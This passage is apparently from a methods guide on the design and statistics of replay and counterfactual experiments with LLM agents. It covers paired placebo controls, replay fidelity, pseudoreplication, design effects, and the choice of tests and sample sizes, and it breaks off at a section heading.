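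Trying the same case several times makes a chance success more likely. Li, Li and colleagues selected conversations in which a model had done worse than it did with the whole task in one prompt, then replaced its earlier replies one at a time. On tasks scored as right or wrong, at least one replacement turned failure into success in 48.4% of conversations. But they tried about six replacements per conversation. If a failed conversation had a 10% chance of succeeding on any replay, six independent replays would include a success $1 - 0.9^6 = 47\%$ of the time. The true chance may be much lower, since they also used the most-probable-token setting. Replaying each conversation six times unaltered would show how much of the 48.4% to expect without any replacement. Across all 2,973 conversations, not only those selected for failure, they estimated that replacing every earlier reply at once produced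 a gain of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Replaying the agent's own action

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) includes the resampled control in its score. Canale and Soulis asked 13 models to examine failed runs of an agent doing office work for an online shop. Each model had to pick one step and supply a better action. The experimenters restored the run to that step, substituted the new action, and let the original agent continue five times. They then restored the same step, replayed the agent's own action, and let it continue five more times. They call this second set the paired placebo. The score is the difference between the two sets' success rates.

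To see what the placebo removes, they also picked steps at random and replayed the agent's own action there. These runs succeeded 27.7% of the time, although nothing had been corrected. Subtracting the paired placebo brought their score to −0.6 points. Runs with the best model's corrections succeeded 55.8% of the time and scored 51.3 points, so almost all of their success was due to the corrections.

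The placebo has to start at the same step as the correction. In the same 62 failed runs, the agent recovered only 3.5% of the time when restarted from the first point where it was about to do something irreversible, far less often than from a random step. Selection explains part of that gap, because Canale and Soulis kept only runs with few recoveries from that first point. Even so, an agent can avoid a mistake if restarted before making it, but may be unable to recover if restarted after an irreversible one.

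In one run, the agent's only recorded fault was a missing or incomplete email to a customer. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43. The agent then succeeded in five of five continuations with seven of these corrections and in four of five with the other two, compared with one of five with the placebo. Another model changed a refund at step 42, and the agent failed all five times. With the placebo, which kept the agent's own refund, it succeeded in three of five continuations, so the correction probably did harm. Without that comparison, the correction would have seemed to have no effect. With only five continuations, the standard error of such a difference can be as large as 32 percentage points, so scores for single runs are rough.

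For messages, the paired placebo is the original message, which the experimenter delivers from the same restored state as many times as the altered one. The recorded run should not serve as the control, particularly if the experimenter chose it because it went badly.

### When a replay can be trusted

All these designs assume that a restored run continues as the original would have. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in an environment where tools failed at random, either 5% or 20% of the time. They used a scripted agent to avoid the randomness of a language model. They saved 24 states and used a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, to confirm that every restored copy was identical to the saved state. The table shows how many of the 24 states had continuations that differed.

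| Comparison | Tools fail 5% of the time | Tools fail 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Two fresh runs with the same random seed | 0 | 0 |
| Five restored copies, compared with one another | 0 | 0 |
| A restored copy, compared with the live run | 9 | 20 |
| The same, after restoring the random stream | 0 | 0 |

A computer's random numbers come from a fixed sequence that depends on a starting value, the seed. The live run had used part of its sequence by the time of the snapshot. The snapshot did not record the run's position in the sequence, so each restored copy started again from the beginning. The copies all drew the same wrong numbers and matched one another exactly. They differed from the live run in 38% and 83% of states, close to what unrelated sequences would produce.

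Comparing restored copies with one another cannot show that the restoration worked. To check that, the experimenter has to compare an unaltered copy with a separately executed run, either the live one or one rebuilt by repeating every recorded step. Copies that share a seed also cannot count as repeated trials, because five identical draws contain no more information than one.

The final grades never differed in any condition, because the script retried failed tools until they worked. Checking only the final grades would have missed the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether such differences would change a language model's behavior.

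They propose that every replay study report a replay certificate, the measured rate at which restored runs match reference runs when nothing has been edited. The agreement needed depends on the claim. To say that a message caused a particular recorded decision, the experimenter needs exact replay, in which an unaltered copy repeats the run step for step. To say that a message raises the rate of some decision, the experimenter needs only for restored and live runs to produce each outcome equally often, within a margin set in advance. Losing the position in the random sequence does little harm to a claim about rates if every copy gets its own seed and the runs with each version of the message start from the same restored state.

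Exact replay may be impossible with a model that another company hosts. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests twice to one such model with the same seed, none of the four comparable pairs of responses matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 repeated calls produced matching responses. Running a model on one's own hardware still doesn't guarantee exact replay. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026) reports that an interrupted simulation began differently when it was rerun with matching seeds. The researchers kept the rerun as a complete new run instead of attaching its ending to the old start.

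A practical alternative is to feed the recorded responses back to the agents, so that the model does not have to reproduce them. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that restarts a group of agents and answers each request with the recorded result. The system stops if a request differs from the recording, and it returns to live operation at the step under study. Replays of failed runs reproduced the original failure 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.0% for full reruns from scratch. The method works only if the surrounding software behaves the same way each time and the experimenter resets any outside files or accounts.

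Researchers also need to define what counts as a match. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web applications. With the published settings, 42 runs matched the original in printed output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random-number generator before every step raised this to 68. Most of the additional matches had previously differed only in printed text, such as the expiry time of a login. When Liu and Lu ignored printed text, 66 runs matched with the published settings and 70 with the resets. Ignoring printed text is safe for recorded code, which runs the same way whatever it prints, but a live agent reads that text and may react to it.

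Reconstructions that match on all three checks can still differ in a way that matters later. In one of the 71 runs, both reconstructions passed every check, but the agent's latest login credential was identical to its first in only one of them. Liu and Lu then ran the same short program from both endpoints, logging out of the latest session and trying to add a playlist with the first credential. One copy added the playlist, and the other refused access.

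## Counting independent observations in a simulated study

A replay experiment can produce thousands of decisions in an afternoon, but many of them come from the same run, message or scenario, so they repeat much of the same information. Reporting the total number of decisions as the sample size would therefore overstate how much independent evidence there is. Before testing whether a difference could be due to chance, a researcher has to decide what counts as one observation.

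Suppose an experimenter tests a communication channel in three scenarios with two models. For each combination of scenario and model, ten pairs of agents play ten rounds with the channel and ten other pairs play ten rounds without it. Each agent writes about 100 tokens per choice. The experimenter could count any of the following as observations.

| Item | Number | Did the experimenter set each one up afresh and independently? |
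|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 240,000 | No, each token depends on the ones before it |
| Choices | 2,400 | No, agents remember their earlier choices |
| Rounds | 1,200 | No, each round continues the last |
| Agents | 240 | No, partners react to each other |
| Runs | 120 | Yes, if each starts with empty memories and its own random seed |
| Scenarios | 3 | Yes, if someone wrote them separately |
| Models | 2 | Only partly, since models often share training data |

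The number of independent observations depends on the claim. A claim about the channel's effect on these two models in these three scenarios has a sample of 120 runs. A claim about scenarios of this kind in general has a sample of three, and a claim about language models in general has a sample of two.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes three levels that researchers tend to confuse. The unit of observation is a single response. The experimental unit is the smallest thing that the researcher independently sampled or manipulated, and the unit of analysis is the level at which the researcher draws a conclusion. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) gives an extreme example in which a student simulates a network once, records the delays of a million packets and reports a tiny standard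 error based on a sample size of a million. Because all the packets come from the same simulation run, the student has only one experimental unit.

The number of independent observations also depends on how the experimenter assigns conditions. In a channel comparison, each run gets one condition, so its rounds don't count as separate observations. In a counterfactual ablation, the experimenter replays a frozen prefix and gives each replay either the real message or a replacement. Replays with different seeds are independent observations of the message's effect at that point in that run. They don't measure how the effect varies across runs, because they all share one history.

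### Pseudoreplication and the design effect

Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, defined pseudoreplication as testing for a treatment effect when treatments have no replicates or the replicates are not independent. Hurlbert found it in 27% of 176 published experiments.

A formula from survey research shows what it costs. If each run contributes $m$ observations, and $r$ is the correlation between two observations from the same run, then

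$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\,r.$$

Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the number of independent observations that would estimate the average equally well. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits the formula to the statistician Kish.

If a study has ten runs of ten rounds, the correlation between rounds in the same run could plausibly be 0.8 in a game where agents copy each other and the first round largely determines the rest. The design effect is then $1 + 9 \times 0.8 = 8.2$, so the 100 rounds carry about as much information as $100/8.2 \approx 12$ independent observations. Treating all 100 as independent would make the standard error 2.9 times too small, and a test meant to give false positives 5% of the time would give them about half the time.

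Making the runs longer adds almost no independent observations. Ten runs of ten rounds are equivalent to about 12 independent observations, and extending each run to 1,000 rounds would raise that only to 12.5. Adding ten more runs of ten rounds would raise it to 24.

The formula assumes that any two rounds of a run are equally correlated and that each run belongs to only one condition. When every prefix appears in both conditions, the relevant correlation is among the differences between the two conditions. This correlation is usually lower, because whatever makes a run easy or hard affects both conditions and cancels out.

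### When agents talk to one another

Many studies create a population by copying one model, let the copies talk, and count each copy as a separate participant. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) examined this practice with eight copies of the open model Qwen3-122B in each run.

The copies had the same system prompt and settings and differed only in a private brief about how to divide a budget. They formed two groups of four, one for each brief, and talked in pairs within their own group for 30 rounds. Each agent completed an unrelated ten-item personality questionnaire before and after the conversations. Zheng and colleagues added up the absolute changes in each agent's scores on five traits. In control runs, the agents received the same briefs but never talked. In another condition, they wrote private notes instead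 of talking, with the same number of model calls as the conversations.

| Condition | Runs per scenario | Drift, community grant | Drift, company budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefs only | 5 | 0.762 | 0.713 |
| Briefs and private notes | 5 | 1.450 | 1.425 |
| Briefs and conversation | 8 | 1.680 | 1.625 |

Conversation raised drift by 0.917 in one scenario and 0.912 in the other, or about 0.18 points per trait on a five-point scale. If conversation had no effect, the probabilities of differences at least this large (the $p$-values) would be 0.0008 and 0.0039. But private notes alone produced about three quarters of the increase. The remaining increases, 0.230 and 0.200, could easily be due to chance, so it is unclear how much the agents' partners contributed.

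Zheng and colleagues conclude that each interacting population is one replicate, however many agents it contains. The rule is sound, but the drift is weak evidence for it, because eight agents could all drift far and still do so independently. Agents are dependent if those from the same run resemble each other more than those from different runs. On the questionnaire, the correlations within runs ranged from −0.079 to 0.129, and the highest came from control runs in which the agents did not talk. That correlation produces the study's maximum reported design effect, 1.91. With so few runs, none of these correlations is distinguishable from zero. The calculation also pools two groups that never spoke to each other, which would dilute any resemblance within a group.

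The agents' wording is better evidence. When they described their views on the budget, members of the same group shared more words than members of different groups. In the conversation runs, this difference in word overlap grew between rounds 5 and 30, from 0.059 to 0.087 in one scenario and from 0.040 to 0.067 in the other. It did not grow among agents that wrote only to themselves. So conversation can make agents more alike on one outcome without a measurable effect on another, and a researcher can't know in advance which outcomes will be affected.

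Counting agents rather than runs as independent observations can change a study's conclusions. Zheng and colleagues analyzed their data first by agent and later by run, and the average differences are the same in both analyses.

| Comparison | Runs | $p$, counting agents | $p$, counting runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation against none, same briefs, community grant | 8 and 5 | below $10^{-7}$ | 0.0008 |
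| Conversation and briefs against neither, company budget | 8 and 3 | 0.002 | 0.0545 |
| Briefs against no briefs, community grant | 5 and 3 | 0.014 | 0.125 |
| Conversation and briefs against neither, simpler memory, community grant | 3 and 3 | $5.9 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0.10 |

Three of the four results are no longer significant at the 5% level. Part of the change in the last row arises because the run-level test cannot give a p-value below 0.10 with three runs per condition. If the agents' answers to this questionnaire were independent, the agent-level p-values would be about right, but a handful of runs is too few to establish independence.

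The study does not always follow its own rule. To test whether agents predict their own group's budgets better than the other group's, it treats 64 agents from eight runs as 64 independent observations and reports a $p$-value of $1.8 \times 10^{-8}$.

One run of a simulated society of a thousand interacting agents is a single observation, and no analysis of its posts can show how differently a second run would have developed. In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) cite reviews that found that nearly all such studies report a single run. They ran their own simulated technology forum 30 times. Zheng and colleagues recommend keeping the average that a study already reports, computing its uncertainty over independent runs, and adding matched runs without interaction.

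### Messages and scenarios are samples too

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether apologies restore trust between agents, and tests one apology in 1,000 independent runs. The runs give a precise estimate of that apology's effect, but not of the effect of apologies in general, because this one may be unusually long, warm or clear.

Biologists faced this problem when they played recorded songs to birds. Kroodsma's *Design of Song Playback Experiments* (1986) describes an imaginary study with flaws taken from several real ones. The experimenter wants to know whether male blue-winged warblers can tell local songs from those of a distant population. One recording represents each place, and ten birds each hear the pair twice, making 20 playbacks. The birds respond differently to the two recordings, so the experimenter concludes that they recognize dialects. But the difference could come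 from background noise or the length of the song in one recording. Kroodsma recommended a new tape for every playback, or at least four or five tapes for 20 playbacks. The sample size is also 10, not 20, because only ten birds took part.

Even with more recordings from the same two places, the local songs might draw a stronger response from every bird of the species, not just local birds. Kroodsma's remedy was to test birds at the distant site as well. The same check applies to a claim that models trust messages from their own copies. If model A follows A's messages more often than B's, the reason may be that A writes more persuasively. Testing B as a receiver would help separate the two explanations.

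Biologists argued about how serious pseudoreplication was. Seventeen researchers from both sides, including Kroodsma, signed a consensus statement in *Design of Playback Experiments* (McGregor, Catchpole and colleagues, 1992). In *Pseudoreplication in playback experiments, revisited a decade later*, Kroodsma, Byers and colleagues (2001) judged that the debate had improved the design of experiments. Schank and Koehnle, in *Pseudoreplication is a pseudoproblem*, objected that pseudoreplication had become a doctrine for accepting or rejecting research, with very little critical analysis behind it.

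Psychologists made an earlier version of this argument. According to the blog post *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Coleman raised it in 1964, and Clark made it widely known in 1973 with *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*. The fallacy is to test people on a small set of words or sentences and draw conclusions about language in general, as if the chosen items were the only ones of interest. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) applies Clark's point to tests of language models.

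Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments to measure the effect of ignoring variation among people or among words. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for only one of these gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended. Tests that allowed for both were very conservative when the words varied little, so they could miss real effects.

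A study needs only one message if its conclusion is only about that message. If a company sends every agent an identically worded safety warning, testing other warnings would answer a different question. Schank and Koehnle's complaint is partly justified here, because a reviewer who demands many messages from every study ignores what the study claims.

A short calculation shows how to divide a fixed budget between messages and repeats. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the true effect from one message to another, $K$ the number of messages, and $n$ the number of replays of each message, with $n$ matching control replays. If single decisions have standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard error of the average effect is

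$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{K} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{Kn}}.$$

Adding replays shrinks only the second term. Suppose effects vary by 15 percentage points from message to message and receivers choose each of two routes about half the time, so $\sigma$ is 50 points.

| Messages | Replays of each | Error from choice of messages | Error from replays | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 15.0 | 2.2 | 15.2 |
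| 5 | 200 | 6.7 | 2.2 | 7.1 |
| 20 | 50 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 3.4 | 0.5 | 3.4 |

The first three designs cost the same, but the third is almost four times as precise as the first. The fourth costs 20 times as much as the third and is only slightly more precise. An experimenter who used the first design would not notice the imprecision, because data from one message contain no information about $\tau$, so the reported standard error would be 2.2.

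The same reasoning applies to scenarios. For example, Zhu's test of messages that the executor needed covers 240 frozen prefixes but only 12 task pairs.

### What each kind of repetition adds

| What the experimenter adds | What the conclusion gains |
|---|---|
| Repeats of the same prompt | Precision about one message, at one point, for one model |
| Whole runs with new seeds | Evidence of how far interactions with the same start can diverge |
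| New messages of the same kind | Evidence about that kind of message |
| New scenarios | Evidence that the effect does not depend on one task |
| New models | Evidence that the effect is not peculiar to one model |

Repeats are easy to run, but additional ones soon add little information. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis by Žatuchin in which going from one repeat to 20 raised the generalizability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. This coefficient measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well scores would hold up under other test conditions. Repeats can also add nothing. When Zheng and colleagues set agents that had no briefs or conversation to always give their most probable answer, all three runs in each scenario produced identical budgets, so each scenario's three runs count as one for that outcome.

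*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that a study with one response per prompt cannot separate the effect of the prompt from random sampling variation, and may attribute both to the prompt. One replay per message is enough for a sound average over many messages, but showing that some messages work better than others requires several replays of each.

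Testing additional models can reveal differences that no number of extra runs on the same model would. With eight conversation runs and five control runs per scenario, Zheng and colleagues found that conversation raised drift by 1.645 and 1.289 in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but by only 0.112 and 0.003 in GPT-4.1-mini. Someone who had tested only DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would have expected a large effect in other models too.

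### Three ways to analyze the data

The simplest remedy is to average within each independent unit, then compare the averages. A run of ten rounds becomes one number, such as its share of cooperative choices. Lin notes that this is mathematically equivalent to more elaborate multilevel models when all units contain the same number of observations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) groups each test prompt with its paraphrases and all the responses to them, and averages within each group before computing anything else. In one measurement, this turned 195 rows of data into 75 units.

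Another option is the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole units. With 30 runs, for example, the analyst draws 30 at random, allowing repeats, keeps every round of each chosen run and recomputes the effect. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval. Drawing rounds instead of runs would be pseudoreplication, because it would treat rounds from the same run as independent. If the claim extends to new scenarios, the analyst has to draw whole scenarios, each with all its runs.

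A mixed model handles several levels at once. It is a regression in which scenarios, messages and runs each contribute a random amount. With $T = 1$ when the receiver gets a message and $T = 0$ when it does not, a suitable model for run $r$ of scenario $s$ with message $m$ is

$$Y = \beta_0 + a_s + u_r + (\beta_1 + b_s + c_m)\,T + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\beta_1$ is the average effect of a message. The terms $a_s$ and $u_r$ allow outcomes in both conditions to be higher in some scenarios and runs than in others, while $b_s$ and $c_m$ allow the effect itself to vary between scenarios and messages. $\varepsilon$ is the remaining chance variation in single decisions. Many analyses include only terms like $a_s$ and $u_r$, which is equivalent to assuming that every message has the same effect in every scenario. If that is false, the standard error for $\beta_1$ is too small.

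Whether to treat models as random is a matter of judgment. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats test items and prompt wordings as random, because its conclusions should also apply to other items and wordings that the researchers might have drawn. It treats models as fixed, because researchers usually pick them deliberately and don't generalize to a population of models. As a check, *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) treated its six models as a sample from a larger population. Differences between models accounted for 36% of the variance in one outcome, but six models give a very imprecise estimate of that share. For most studies of messages, it is clearer to report each model separately and limit the claim to the models tested.

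### Why few clusters cause trouble

All of these methods have to estimate how much runs or scenarios differ, and they can learn this only from the runs or scenarios in the study. Five runs may happen to be unusually alike, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The cluster bootstrap is particularly vulnerable, since five runs allow only 126 different resamples. For an average over five runs, its 95% interval is only about 63% as wide as it should be, and a test based on it gives false positives about 15% of the time. With 20 runs, the rate is still about 7%. (These figures assume that run averages roughly follow a bell curve.)

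The standard corrections for clustered data are also unreliable when there are few clusters. Didenko and colleagues cite about 50 clusters as a common minimum and put the false-positive rate at 8% to 12% for studies that treat 11 to 20 models as clusters. Lin suggests extra corrections below roughly 20 clusters, though no single cutoff works for every design. Lin also advises treating the results as essentially descriptive when there are fewer than about five clusters.

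With few runs, it is safer to average the results within each run and use Student's $t$ distribution. For five runs, the standard error is multiplied by 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 to allow for the poor estimate of variation. An exact test, which reassigns the condition labels among whole runs, avoids estimating that variation. Neither method can compensate for untested scenarios. If the budget is fixed, shorter runs in more scenarios usually support a broader conclusion.

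### Finding the true sample size in a published paper

1. Write down the claim, including the messages, scenarios and models it is supposed to cover.
2. Find out what the experimenter assigned to the conditions, such as single replays, whole runs or whole scenarios.
3. Count how many of those units started afresh. Multiply out the design to see where the reported sample size comes from, and check for shared seeds, shared memories or identical outputs.
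4. Count the distinct messages, scenarios and models. Rewordings of one template belong together.
5. Check what the error bars or tests treat as independent. The sample size printed beside a $p$-value often reveals it.
6. If that unit is too small for the claim, recompute the result from run or scenario averages. If the paper does not publish them, try the design effect with several plausible correlations.

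In Lorè and colleagues' replay experiment, the number of independent observations varies widely with the claim being tested. The experiment has 38,400 action choices, from 1,920 runs with two agents and ten rounds each. For a claim about how the latest message affects Qwen in these games, the sample is Qwen's 480 runs. For a claim about two-player games in general, it is four games, and for one about language models in general, it is four models. The number of models matters most when interpreting the average results, because the four models reacted so differently.

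## Choosing a significance test and a sample size

An experimenter runs a cooperation scenario 20 times, 10 with a communication channel and 10 without. The agents cooperate in 8 of the runs with the channel and 3 of the runs without it. Each run starts afresh, so the 20 observations are independent. Because agents choose partly at random, this difference of 50 percentage points could be due to chance. A significance test calculates how likely a difference at least this large would be if the channel had no effect.

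The test produces a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if communication had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05. A small p-value does not mean that the effect is large. It is also not the probability that communication has no effect, because that probability also depends on how plausible an effect was before the test. Suppose that experimenters test 1,000 messages, that 100 of them have a real effect, and that each test detects a real effect 80% of the time. The tests will find 80 real effects, but they will also give false positives for about 45 (5%) of the 900 messages that have no effect. So about 36% of the significant results (45 of 125) will be false.

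The appropriate test depends on how the experimenter formed the two conditions and on what each run yields.

| What the experimenter compares | Outcome is yes or no | Outcome is a number |
|---|---|---|
| Separate runs | Fisher's exact test | Permutation test, which shuffles the condition labels among runs |
| Matched runs, or branches from the same frozen prefix | Exact McNemar test | Sign-flip test |

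If each prefix has several replays per condition, the experimenter should average them first and apply the sign-flip test to the averages.

### Separate runs

Fisher's exact test takes the total of 11 cooperative runs as given. It asks how often a random division of the 20 runs into two groups of ten would be at least as lopsided as the real one. The probability that exactly $k$ cooperative runs land in the channel group is

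$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{10}{k}\binom{10}{11-k}}{\binom{20}{11}}.$$

The probability is 0.0322 for eight, 0.0027 for nine and 0.0001 for ten, for a total of 0.035. A random division is just as likely to favor the silent runs by the same amount, so the two-sided p-value is 0.070. With so few runs, even this 50-point difference is not significant.

If each run had ten rounds and the agents behaved the same way in every round, an experimenter who counted rounds instead of runs would compare 80 of 100 with 30 of 100. The p-value would be far below one in a million, but only because of pseudoreplication, which here means treating rounds from the same run as independent.

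In small samples, Fisher's test gives fewer false positives than the nominal 5%. If the true cooperation rate were 50% in both conditions, only 1.3% of studies with ten runs per condition would give a false positive. A variant called the mid-p test counts only half the probability of the observed outcome, which lowers the p-value here to 0.038. A one-sided test, which considers only the possibility that communication helps, gives 0.035. Both values are below the 0.05 threshold, while the standard two-sided Fisher p-value is above it, so the experimenter has to choose a test before seeing the data. Krishnamachari recommends two-sided tests unless the researcher committed to a direction in advance for a good reason.

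### Branches from the same prefix

Suppose an experimenter takes one frozen prefix from each of 20 runs and has an executor agent decide twice from each one, once after the real message and once after a placebo.

| | Violation after the placebo | No violation after the placebo |
|---|---|---|
| **Violation after the real message** | 8 | 6 |
| **No violation after the real message** | 0 | 6 |

The executor breaks the rule in 14 cases with the real message and 8 with the placebo, a difference of 30 points. In 14 of the 20 pairs, the two branches had the same outcome, so those pairs cannot show which message does more harm. The exact McNemar test uses only the other six. If the choice of message made no difference, each of the six would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. All six went the same way, so

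$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^6 = 0.031.$$

Fisher's exact test, which ignores the pairing, gives a p-value of about 0.11 for 14 of 20 against 8 of 20. Pairing removes the variation between prefixes.

In general, if $b$ pairs changed in one direction and $c$ in the other, with $b > c$, then

$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{c}\binom{b+c}{i}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}.$$

One contrary pair can matter a good deal. With six changes in one direction and one in the other, p rises to 0.125.

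The exact McNemar test is also conservative. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) calculated the test's false-positive rate for 9,595 combinations of sample size and outcome probabilities. The rate averaged 2.0% overall and 0.9% in samples of 10 to 30 pairs. The mid-p version's rate averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. To detect a 25-point difference 80% of the time, the exact test needed 49 pairs on average and the mid-p test needed 43.

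Fagerland and colleagues advise against ever reporting the exact version. That advice may be too strong, because only the exact test guarantees a false-positive rate below 5%, and some readers will want that. In the executor example, both versions lead to the same conclusion, since mid-p is 0.016.

### The smallest p-value a design can reach

When the outcome is a number, the sign-flip test serves the same purpose for pairs. Suppose an experimenter runs six configurations with and without a channel, and the channel changes the share of cooperative choices by +40, +30, +20, +20, +10 and −10 points. The average is 18.3 points and the total is 110. If the channel had no effect, each difference was equally likely to have the opposite sign, so all $2^6 = 64$ patterns of signs are equally likely. Three patterns give a total of at least 110: the observed one, the one with the signs of the two 10s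 swapped, and the one with every sign positive. Three more give −110 or less, so the two-sided p-value is $6/64 = 0.094$.

The most extreme result possible is one in which every difference has the same sign. Its mirror image is equally extreme, so the smallest two-sided p-value for $n$ pairs is

$$p_{\min} = \frac{2}{2^n}.$$

Five pairs cannot give a p-value below 0.0625, however large the effect. For a permutation test on separate runs, the smallest possible p-value is 2 divided by $\binom{2n}{n}$, the number of ways to divide $2n$ runs into two equal groups.

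| Pairs, or runs per condition | Smallest p, pairs | Smallest p, separate runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.0079 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.0022 |
| 8 | 0.0078 | 0.00016 |
| 12 | 0.00049 | 0.0000007 |

The exact McNemar test is a sign-flip test in which every difference is +1, 0 or −1. Flipping the sign of a zero changes nothing, so only pairs in which the decision changed count toward $n$. An experiment with 1,000 pairs therefore cannot reach significance at the 0.05 level if the decision changed in only five of them.

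With many pairs, listing every pattern takes too long. The program described in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) lists all patterns for up to 12 pairs and samples them at random for more than 12. With $N$ random patterns, the smallest p-value it can report is $1/(N+1)$, so a very small p-value requires a large $N$.

### Intervals for small samples

A confidence interval is more informative than a p-value because it gives the range of effects compatible with the data. The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it for tests of language models. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent observations roughly follows a bell curve.

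The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval is unreliable when there are few runs. For 8 cooperative runs out of 10, it gives an interval from 55% to 105%. For 0 out of 20, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the true rate were certainly zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows both failures on a real benchmark with 20 questions. In its simulations, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time even with 100 observations. Miller's advice suits exams with thousands of questions, but few studies of messages have that many independent runs.

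Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for a single rate. If $\hat{p}$ is the observed rate in $n$ runs and $z$ is 1.96, its ends are

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

This gives 49% to 94% for the runs with the channel and 11% to 60% for those without. The overlap between these intervals does not settle whether the rates differ, because equal rates would require both estimates to be off in opposite directions at once. Newcombe's method combines the two intervals into one for the difference, about 7 to 74 percentage points. This interval excludes zero even though Fisher's p-value is 0.070, because Fisher's test is more conservative. With only ten runs per condition, the size of the effect remains very uncertain.

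Bowyer and colleagues also recommend Bayesian intervals, which start from an assumption about how plausible each rate is before the experiment. If every rate is equally plausible, the data give a 98.5% probability that the true cooperation rate is higher with the channel. Calculating such a probability requires a starting assumption, so a p-value can't provide it, although people often read p-values that way.

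#### When nothing happens

An experimenter who sees no violations in 20 runs still cannot rule out a violation rate of up to about 14%. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of 20 clean runs is $(1-p)^{20}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is 13.9%. A two-sided 95% interval goes up to about 17%. After $n$ clean runs, the one-sided limit is roughly $3/n$, so showing that violations happen in less than 1% of runs takes about 300 clean runs.

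In Zhu's office-work experiments, Claude Sonnet 5 never recommended acting directly in 240 prefixes. If those prefixes were independent, the true rate would be at most about 1.2%. But they came from 48 pairs of tasks with five repetitions each. If the repetitions added no information, the limit would be about 6%.

### How many runs are enough?

The power of a test is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For two groups of separate runs with true rates $p_0$ and $p_1$, whose average is $\bar{p}$, the number of runs needed in each condition is about

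$$n = \frac{\left[1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)}\right]^2}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}.$$

In the formula, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false-positive rate and 0.84 to 80% power. If agents cooperate in 30% of runs without a communication channel, the formula gives the following sample sizes. The last column includes a standard adjustment because Fisher's test is conservative.

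| True rate with the channel | Runs per condition | Runs per condition, Fisher's test |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 356 | 376 |
| 50% | 93 | 103 |
| 60% | 42 | 49 |
| 80% | 15 | 19 |

Halving the effect size roughly quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. A pilot can easily overestimate the effect, which would make the planned sample too small, so the calculation should use the smallest effect that would matter in practice.

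Pairing can reduce the requirement. If a share $d$ of pairs changes outcome and the net effect is $\delta$, the number of pairs needed is about

$$n = \frac{\left[1.96\sqrt{d} + 0.84\sqrt{d - \delta^2}\right]^2}{\delta^2}.$$

Suppose the same rise from 30% to 50% occurs because the channel makes 25% of configurations cooperative and stops 5% from being cooperative. Then $d$ is 0.30, and 57 pairs are enough. If the two runs of a configuration were unrelated, $d$ would be 0.50 and the experimenter would need 96 pairs. Matching runs on an irrelevant feature leaves them unrelated, so it doesn't reduce the number of pairs needed.

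Miller gives a similar formula for scores averaged over repeated answers. In one of his examples, an exam with 198 questions and one answer to each can reliably detect a difference of 13.2 points between two models. With ten answers to each question, the detectable difference falls to 7.5 points, but with ten times as many questions and one answer to each, it would fall to about 4.2. Similarly, in a message ablation, adding independent prefixes helps more than spending the same number of runs on extra replays of each prefix.

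All of these formulas give the number of independent units needed, so clustered data need more observations. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested whether a pilot can predict how many more. The average score on 100 math problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from its own template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. Pilots on 15 other questions typically predicted a 3.49-fold increase, compared with 3.52-fold in the held-out data, though individual pilots were off by up to 16%.

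#### Why small studies exaggerate

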